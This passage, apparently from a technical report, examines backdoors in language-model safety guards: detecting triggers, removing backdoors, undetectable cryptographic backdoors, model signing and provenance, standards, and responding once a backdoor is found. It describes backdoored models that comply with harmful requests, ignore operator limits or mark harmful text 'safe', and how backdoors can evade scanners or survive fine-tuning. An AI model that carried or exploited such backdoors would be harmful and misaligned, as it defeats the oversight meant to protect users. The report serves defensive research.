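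Patronus inserts random words into clean texts. It then uses gradients to estimate which replacement words would make the vectors for texts with the same inserted word more alike, and the vectors for other texts more different. After many replacements, it reports a word as a trigger if texts containing it have a similarity below 0.4 to their originals and above 0.9 to each other. This requires the model's weights and a small collection of clean text, but not the attacker's data.

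Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors in 436 models and identified all but one as backdoored, with no false alarms on 15 clean models. Finding every trigger in a model was harder. The most thorough search found nearly all the single-token triggers but only 77–86% of the whole-word triggers, depending on the attack. When they adapted one attack to make the vectors for different triggers more alike, Patronus still found most of the triggers.

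Nearly all the tested models were encoders or similar older networks. The largest was GPT-Neo, a decoder with 1.3 billion parameters. Patronus also searches for exactly the pattern these attacks create, so its high detection rate does not apply to backdoors that work in other ways, such as the one that made Hu and colleagues' agents run a command.

A trigger can also be a writing style, which a search for words would miss. Zhao and colleagues argue that operators could catch such triggers by monitoring inputs, because texts rewritten in a biblical style had unusually similar vectors. However, this monitoring might also flag a user who was quoting scripture.

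### Training a model to report its own trigger

*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) describes a way to train backdoored models to name their own triggers. The researchers first reversed the questions and answers in the data that had planted the backdoor, so that the model learned to predict a triggered prompt from a harmful response. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model proposed a trigger, the researchers added it to ten prompts, and the model scored higher the more often the trigger produced the payload. Short proposals scored higher than long ones that worked equally well.

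They tested this on five backdoors, four in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one in a Qwen coding model. They scored the best of five guesses by its overlap with the true trigger, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match. The models scored at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1 afterwards. The lowest score after training was for a trigger of ten repeated characters. The model proposed only five of them, but those were enough to activate the backdoor.

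This method needs much more information than the other two. The developer must know the payload and have the poisoned training data, because reinforcement learning failed without the reversal step. Guard developers rarely have that data, and a developer who had it could search it for the trigger directly. The experiments started from models known to contain backdoors, so they do not show what triggers a clean model would output after the same training.

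The table compares the three methods.

| Method | What the developer needs | Tested on | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | 47 backdoored language models, up to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with a fixed phrase; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Model files and some clean text | 436 backdoored models, mostly encoders | 435 of 436 | 0 of 15 clean models |
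| Shen, Cheng and colleagues | Model files, poisoned data and knowledge of the payload | 5 backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | All or part of the trigger in each case | Not measured on clean models |

### Does a developer need to know the payload?

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender cannot find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. Ordinary models respond to countless phrases in ways that resemble a backdoor. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, so a search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would produce many false alarms.

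Microsoft's scanner finds candidate triggers without information about the payload, which is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. But its last step uses one test for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, so using it still requires some idea of what to look for.

A guard developer has an advantage in finding a backdoor because they already know the most important payload, a verdict of "safe" on harmful text. They could add each token in the vocabulary to a set of harmful prompts and see which tokens change the verdict. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 20 prompts, this would take about 2.6 million verdicts, which is feasible for a small guard. Trying every pair of tokens would take more than 300 billion verdicts.

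Hughes and colleagues tried a scan like this on chat models, using about 12,000 tokens. They built a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In most of the models backdoored to comply with harmful requests, the planted trigger worked very well, but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. These extra triggers make it easier to notice that something is wrong with a model, but harder to identify which trigger the attacker planted.

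Hughes and colleagues also tried GCG, a common method that uses gradients to find text that makes a model comply. It found working jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Their best method looked for tokens that sharply changed how much the model relied on the weights responsible for refusal, and it recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

They observed that training a model to classify code as "safe" when a trigger word was present also made it classify other kinds of content as "safe" when they contained the word. This is relevant to guards because a backdoor learned in one classification task may work in another, although the experiment did not test whether a backdoor would survive training a guard on clean data.

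### What happens when the attacker knows the method?

An attacker can train a backdoor to avoid the signal that a scanner uses. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested a method that examines only the weights of a fine-tuned model, without running it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the method ranked part of the trigger above every other token. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty on the signal. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model's weights, but it no longer ranked first overall.

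Bullwinkel and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in their scanner. An attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, so that recovering part of the trigger would no longer expose the backdoor. Such training may also make the backdoor less reliable, as happened with some of the attacks that Zhao and colleagues adapted to evade Patronus. A high detection rate on ordinary backdoors is therefore weak evidence that the scanner would detect a backdoor made by someone with access to it.

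### How much do removal methods leave behind?

In the experiments described earlier, clean fine-tuning removed some backdoors completely and barely affected others. Another option is to prune the parts of a network that are inactive on clean text.

Zhao and colleagues compared these methods with their own, which they call adversarial fine-tuning. They add the triggers found by Patronus to the developer's training examples and keep the correct labels, which teaches the classifier to ignore the triggers. The table shows the success rates of one version of the fixed-vector attack against classifiers fine-tuned from BERT.

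| Task | Clean base | Clean fine-tuning only | Pruning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts | 30.9% | 100% | 98.4% | 29.9% |
| Film reviews | 8.0% | 100% | 48.0% | 7.7% |
| Spam (Enron) | 0.4% | 58.6% | 49.9% | 0.7% |
| Spam (Ling) | 4.1% | 98.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |

Pruning worked on one spam dataset but barely affected the backdoor in the detector of offensive posts, the task closest to a guard model's. It lowered the classifiers' accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to about that of a clean model on all four tasks, with no loss of accuracy, but the triggers must be found first.

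A developer who cannot find the trigger can still try to remove the backdoor. One method, BEEAR, searches for a change to the model's internal vectors that produces the bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. Shen, Cheng and colleagues compared it with training on the triggers their own models had named. The table shows how often the payload appeared when the trigger was present.

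| Backdoor | Before | BEEAR | Training on named triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 79.4% | 18.2% | 4.7% |
| The same, planted using harmless examples | 67.3% | 42.0% | 5.1% |
| Ignores limits set by the operator | 85.4% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Produces gibberish | 100% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Writes insecure code | 53.6% | 48.2% | 0% |

BEEAR nearly removed two of the backdoors, but the model then did much worse on other tests. After BEEAR was used on the backdoor that made the model ignore the operator's limits, the model's score on XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests, fell from 69.6% to 10.8%. After it was used on the gibberish backdoor, the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 39.7% to 11.9%. A guard with a similar loss could block many harmless messages.

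Training on the named triggers did less damage, although XSTest scores still fell by 10 to 16 points for two of the backdoors. It had the advantage of reusing the original training data, which a real developer might not have.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a more positive result for targeted latent adversarial training, another method that disturbs a model's internal states during training. According to the paper, the method improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, but this finding is limited to the models tested.

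### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. The attacker they considered trains a classifier for a client and fully controls the training.

Their first method can add a backdoor to any classifier by using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a component that checks each input for a valid signature and changes the label if it finds one. The attacker can then use the key to sign any input by altering it slightly. A tester who lacks the key and can only submit inputs has no practical way to find even one on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This assumes that secure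 signature schemes exist, which cryptographers widely believe. But someone who inspects the weights might notice the signature-checking component.

Their second method hides the backdoor even from someone with all the weights and training data, but it applies only to much simpler models, in which one layer has random weights and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker secretly draws the random weights from a different distribution. No efficient test can distinguish the two distributions, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

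The paper also proves that an attacker can make a backdoor persist under gradient descent, the basis of nearly all fine-tuning. The attacker combines three copies of the network and outputs the majority label. A tiny change to any single weight affects only one copy, so it cannot change the majority. Every gradient is therefore zero, and training leaves the weights unchanged. But this also means that fine-tuning could not turn the network into a safety classifier, so a developer who tried would soon notice the problem.

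These proofs show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but they don't show that backdoors in practice are undetectable, because they cover only backdoors that an expert designs and builds into a classifier. A language model learns a backdoor from poisoned documents through ordinary training, which often leaves traces such as memorised examples. No one has proved that the second method works for a modern language model. The first method is a more realistic concern for a tampered checkpoint, since the attacker can change the network directly, but the proof does not show that the added component would survive full fine-tuning.

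A scanner cannot guarantee that a model has no backdoor. If it finds nothing, the developer has evidence against the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can detect, but little evidence about other kinds.

### Is it better to check the base or every guard?

Checking the base once costs less than checking each model made from it, and it covers all of them, including the chatbot. The developer can also reject the base before paying for fine-tuning. If the check misses a backdoor, though, every guard may inherit it.

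Some backdoors are also harder to detect in the base model. The one in Hu and colleagues' agents, for example, barely worked until instruction training. Checking the base model cannot find poison that enters later through the guard's own training data.

Checking each guard avoids these problems and lets the developer search for a single payload, a false "safe" verdict. But the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of guards. If a scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models and its errors are independent, a developer with ten clean guards has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Missed detections are less likely to be independent, because guards from one base may share the same trigger, and a scanner that misses it in one guard may miss it in the others.

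Defenders can likewise try to remove a backdoor from the base model or from each classifier. Zhao and colleagues also tried cleaning BERT before fine-tuning it, by training it to give the same vectors with and without the triggers they had found. Against a second version of the fixed-vector attack, this worked about as well on eight of nine tasks as adversarially fine-tuning each classifier. On the ninth, detecting offensive posts, the attack still succeeded 45.6% of the time, compared with 31.1% after adversarial fine-tuning and 30.9% with a clean base model.

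### Would a signal in the base still be visible in the guard?

Fine-tuning can remove the signal used to detect a backdoor without removing the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues argue that methods that identify a backdoor by its internal vectors have this weakness, because fine-tuning shifts those vectors. The trigger is a piece of text, so fine-tuning does not change it.

The signals used by Microsoft's scanner might also weaken when a poisoned base model is fine-tuned into a guard. A guard trained to output only verdicts may no longer reproduce memorised documents. Its output is also far less random than a chatbot's. If a guard already gives one verdict a probability of 99%, a trigger can hardly make its answer more predictable. A change from "unsafe" to "safe" would still be easy to measure, so a scanner for guards would need to rely more on such changes. Nobody appears to have measured how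 any of these signals change during this fine-tuning.

A developer who used LoRA can avoid part of this problem by removing the adapter and scanning the original base. After full fine-tuning, the developer needs a saved copy of the base to scan.

A developer can also search the base for triggers and then test each candidate on the guards. Testing ten candidates on 500 harmful prompts would take only 5,000 verdicts per guard, plus 500 without a trigger for comparison. If a candidate produces many more "safe" verdicts than it does in a guard made from a clean base, the guard has probably inherited the backdoor. If not, the backdoor may have disappeared during fine-tuning, or the search may have found the wrong string.

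## What can developers verify about a base model, and what do standards ask of them?

A developer can scan a model's weights for a backdoor, and can also check records of who published the files, what data went into the model, and which earlier models it came from. These records seldom reveal a backdoor, but they can rule out some of the ways an attacker might have planted one. They also help a developer work out what to replace after someone finds a backdoor.

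### Signing a model

Model signing lets a developer check that a downloaded model is exactly the one its publisher released. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation. It works in four steps:

1. The publisher runs each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight produces a completely different number.
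2. The publisher lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, then signs the manifest with a private key.
3. The developer downloads the model and the signature, and obtains the publisher's public key from a source they trust.
4. Before loading the model, the developer checks the signature, recomputes every hash and compares the results with the manifest.

If everything matches, the files are the ones that the holder of the private key signed. This check would detect whether someone had altered a checkpoint after the publisher signed it, but it would not show that the training data were clean. A publisher who had unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents would sign the poisoned weights, and the files would still pass the check.

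A signature also traces a model only to the party that signed it. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One of its examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that the copy came from NVIDIA, but a developer would have to compare it with Meta's release to check that the two match.

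IBM signs models in its Granite family, the starting point for Granite Guardian, but calls the signing feature experimental. A signature helps only if someone checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to set up the check themselves when they download a model to serve it.

Many developers appear to skip such checks. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, mostly for dangers such as files that can run malicious code. They found references to these models in more than 5,000 public code repositories. None of the recurring patterns they extracted from a sample of that code included a check of the model's origin. This result may understate how often developers verify models, because those who use flagged models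 may be less careful than average and a search for common patterns could miss rare checks.

The signature should cover everything the operator will load. The format that Maruseac and colleagues describe can include configuration files and tokenizers as well as weights. However, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign a whole release. If they sign only the weights, an attacker can still alter the chat template, as in the Hugging Face demonstration described earlier.

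### Compressed copies

Operators often run a quantised copy of a model, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and time. These savings are useful for a guard that reads every message. But quantising changes the model's files, so the publisher's signature no longer matches them. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature does not show that the copy came from the original weights.

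An outsider could check this by quantising the original again and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a format for running models locally. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment used to make the file.

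The missing information can be small. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format from the published details. They then added a setting for how the software rounds numbers and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network. With these additions, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

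An exact match rules out tampering during quantisation but not a backdoor in the original weights, because a faithful copy of a poisoned model would also match.

### Records of training data

A publisher can also hash a dataset so that anyone who downloads it later can tell whether it has changed. This would defeat the attack in which Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains, because the new images would not match the recorded hashes. C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording the origin of digital content, describes storing a dataset's hash in a signed record in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*.

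The hash is useful only if the data were clean when the publisher computed it. Poisoned comments that had already passed the crawler and the filters would be part of the hashed dataset, so a copy containing them would still match the hash.

If someone discovers a poisoned web page, a record of the training corpus can still help identify which models trained on it. An internet draft by Sharif, which is one person's proposal and not an adopted standard, would record a corpus in a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until a single hash represents the whole corpus. Proving that a document was in a corpus of one billion documents would then take only about 30 hashes, since 2³⁰ is about one billion.

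Such a proof concerns the corpus, and a developer could train the model on other data. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that there was no efficient way to cryptographically link records of training data to the models derived from it. Researchers have built systems that aim to do this. One, AICert, uses secure hardware to produce evidence linking the hashes of the datasets and the training settings to the resulting model. Maruseac describes dataset signatures as a later goal of the model-signing project.

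### Bills of materials and family trees

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components and related details, including its datasets, software and licence. For a guard, the most useful entry would be the base model, preferably with its hash. If the developers of Aegis, Llama Guard and Llama 2 each published such a list with hashes, anyone could trace Aegis back through Llama Guard to Llama 2.

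Most public models don't come with enough information to do this. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit, to generate bills of materials from the public pages of 97,940 models. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Only 39.35% of the bills listed any datasets. These figures may understate what publishers disclose, because the tool may not have been able to read everything on the pages. The fields the paper reports do not include the base model.

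Hugging Face has a separate tag for a model's parent, but publishers can leave it blank or fill it in wrongly. *TensorDex* (2026) reports that 74.2% of the site's 2.75 million repositories had no information about the model's family in March 2026. Among the most-downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. Some of these models were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share that have a parent but don't name it is somewhat lower.

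A developer can sometimes identify a model's ancestor from its weights, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that downloads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model and compares samples of its weights with those of known base models. On one of its measures, cosine similarity (maximum 1), a quantised copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

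Bin Adil and Aamir ran a small test of the tool on 15 models whose publishers had documented their origins. It identified the correct parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the eight candidates, and it made no false matches. The tool may be unable to distinguish between two closely related bases, such as successive versions of Mistral 7B, and someone might be able to hide a model's origin by disguising the weights. It also cannot detect distillation, so it would miss a compromised model whose only role was to label the guard's training data.

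### What do current standards say?

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards agency NIST (2025) warns that backdoors in a pretrained model can persist after users fine-tune it or give it more safety training. To protect training data, NIST recommends checking downloads against published hashes and filtering out suspicious examples, though it says poisoned data may be very difficult to find in a large corpus.

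For models, NIST cautions that ordinary vulnerability scans are not enough. It mentions research on finding backdoors inside a network and on detecting triggers while a model is in use. It also advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and to limit the potential harm from attacker-controlled outputs. Applied to a guard, this would mean that a verdict of "safe" should never be enough on its own to allow a dangerous action. NIST describes the guidelines as voluntary.

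OWASP publishes a list of the main security risks for applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, warns that attackers can tamper with or poison third-party models and data, and that LoRA and similar methods bring new risks. Another, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, covers the poisoning itself. The list is advice and has no legal force.

The EU's AI Act is binding. Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for providers whose models pose systemic risk. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers covered by Article 55. That chapter would therefore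 rarely apply to a company that makes only a small guard model.

According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the chapter requires providers to register every device and location that stores unreleased weights, prevent unauthorised copying and access, and restrict entry to data centres. These measures would make it harder for an insider to alter a checkpoint, but they would not help a guard developer decide whether to trust weights that another company had already published.

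None of these measures addresses the problem of a system and its safeguards sharing a base model, and NIST's section on supply-chain attacks does not mention it. A developer could check every hash and signature and still build the chatbot and both of its safeguards from the same poisoned file.

### What would a safety case have to claim?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a system whose layers share a base, it could make five claims:

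| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows where every layer came from | Signed training records; comparison of weights | Influence from models that wrote or labelled training data |
| The deployed files are the ones the developer examined | Signature checks at loading; exact reproduction of quantised copies | Backdoors already in those files |
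| The base has no backdoor | Data records, filtering and scans | Backdoors that the scans cannot detect |
| Guard training would remove a backdoor | Guards built from deliberately poisoned copies of the base | Backdoors unlike the planted ones |
| Some layer would stop a triggered request anyway | Tests of a layer that does not use the base | Poison in both bases; requests that the layer misses |

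If the first two claims hold, the rest of the argument applies to the system in use. The developer then needs only one of the other three to hold. Since none of those three can be certain, a good safety case would probably offer evidence for all of them.

A clean scan is limited evidence that the base model has no backdoor. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%, and the scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.13%. If it catches only 10% of backdoors of the type present, the chance falls only to 0.95%. The developer doesn't know which figure applies, because an attacker would have chosen the type of backdoor.

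To support the claim about guard training, the developer could plant backdoors in copies of the base model, train each copy into a guard in the usual way, and test the triggers. If none of 30 planted backdoors survived, the true survival rate for backdoors of that kind could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Planting backdoors by altering weights or by further training would take far less compute than reproducing ones learned early in pretraining, but the planted ones might behave differently.

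The last claim is the easiest to test because the developer doesn't need to find or imitate a backdoor. They can simulate the worst case by setting every guard built on the base to answer "safe" and replacing the chatbot with a version trained to comply with everything. They can then measure how much protection the remaining layers provide by the share of harmful requests that still gets through. The result would be reassuring only if those layers had no connection to the poison.

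Outsiders can't assess any of these claims unless the developer discloses where the layers came from. NVIDIA's model cards for its two guards name each guard's starting model, which is enough to reveal a shared base. The cards would be more useful if they also included the hash of the starting file.

### What should happen after someone finds a backdoor?

Suppose a bank's security team finds a string that makes its prompt guard label any message "safe". The bank could block messages that contain the string, but this would be only a stopgap, because Hu and colleagues found that variants of a trigger can work almost as well. Taking the guard out of service would be safer if the bank could send messages to a human or to a guard fine-tuned from a different base model in the meantime.

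The team then has to find out where the backdoor entered. They can compare the hash of their base model with the publisher's. If the hashes differ, someone may have altered or substituted the bank's copy, and other users of the official file may be safe. If they match, the publisher and the file's other users need a warning.

Testing the trigger on each ancestor can narrow the search further. In a purely hypothetical case, a developer who found a backdoor in Aegis could test its two ancestors:

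| Where the trigger works | Most likely source | Other models to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama Guard and Aegis | Llama 2 7B | Everything made from Llama 2 7B |
| Llama Guard and Aegis | Llama Guard's training or published file | Everything made from Llama Guard |
| Aegis only | Aegis's training or published file | Everything made from Aegis |

Finding no backdoor in an ancestor model does not fully rule one out. A backdoor can stay inactive until later training, as it did in some of Hu and colleagues' runs. A backdoor that seemed to originate in Llama Guard could therefore have come from Llama 2.

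**Tracing the descendants.** Every model made from the poisoned one is now suspect, including chatbots, other guards, quantised copies and merged models. Models that learned from its outputs or labels are suspect too. Nguyen and colleagues report that one flagged sentiment classifier had 24 fine-tuned descendants and that 82 public applications on Hugging Face used it.

Nguyen and colleagues traced descendants through the parent tags on Hugging Face and found 419 across all the flagged models. The true number is probably higher, because many tags are missing. If each parent link had a 45.7% chance of being recorded, the rate for the most-downloaded fifth of models, a search would find that share of the models made directly from the poisoned one. It would find only about 21% of those two steps away, because both links would need to be recorded. Comparing weights could recover some of the missing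 links.

The publisher of a poisoned base model should remove its files, but copies will remain on other people's computers. These copies will still pass a signature check because they have not changed since the publisher signed them. Operators therefore also need a list of files to reject. Listing the hashes of the poisoned files would block exact copies but not models derived from them, because fine-tuning or quantising a model changes its hash. Each known descendant would need its own entry.

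**Rebuilding from a clean checkpoint.** NIST discusses a similar problem under machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a model. Exact methods retrain the model without the data, from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights, which takes less compute but gives weaker guarantees.

How far back the developer must go depends on when the poison entered. If it came from instruction training, the pretrained checkpoint should be clean, but if it came from web text, there may be no useful clean checkpoint. When 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a corpus, the first one appears on average after 1/251 of training, or 0.4%. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, that is about 1 billion tokens into a run of 260 billion. Going back to a checkpoint from before the first poisoned document would mean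 repeating almost all of pretraining.

A guard developer usually can't repeat someone else's pretraining, so they would realistically have to switch to another base or wait for a clean release. They would then replace any labels that the compromised model had supplied, fine-tune the guard again, and test it with the known trigger. Reusing a LoRA adapter made for the poisoned base isn't a reliable way to avoid this retraining, because the adapter was fitted to that base's weights and may work badly with different ones.

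### Why is patching one guard not enough?

The quickest repair would be to train the prompt guard on harmful messages that contain the trigger, correctly labeled "unsafe". This may work well for that trigger, but an attacker can plant several (Shen, Ji and colleagues put eight in one model), and the bank would have trained the guard to resist only the one it knew about.

The repair also changes only one model's weights, so the response guard and the chatbot keep whatever they inherited from the base model. In the earlier three-layer illustration, 6.7% of triggered requests would get through even after a perfect patch, 67 times the rate for ordinary harmful requests.

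A fully fine-tuned guard contains altered copies of its base model's weights, so it can't load a corrected base the way every program that uses a faulty software library can often load a single fixed version. When a publisher releases a clean base model, the developer of each affected guard has to train the guard again from that model.
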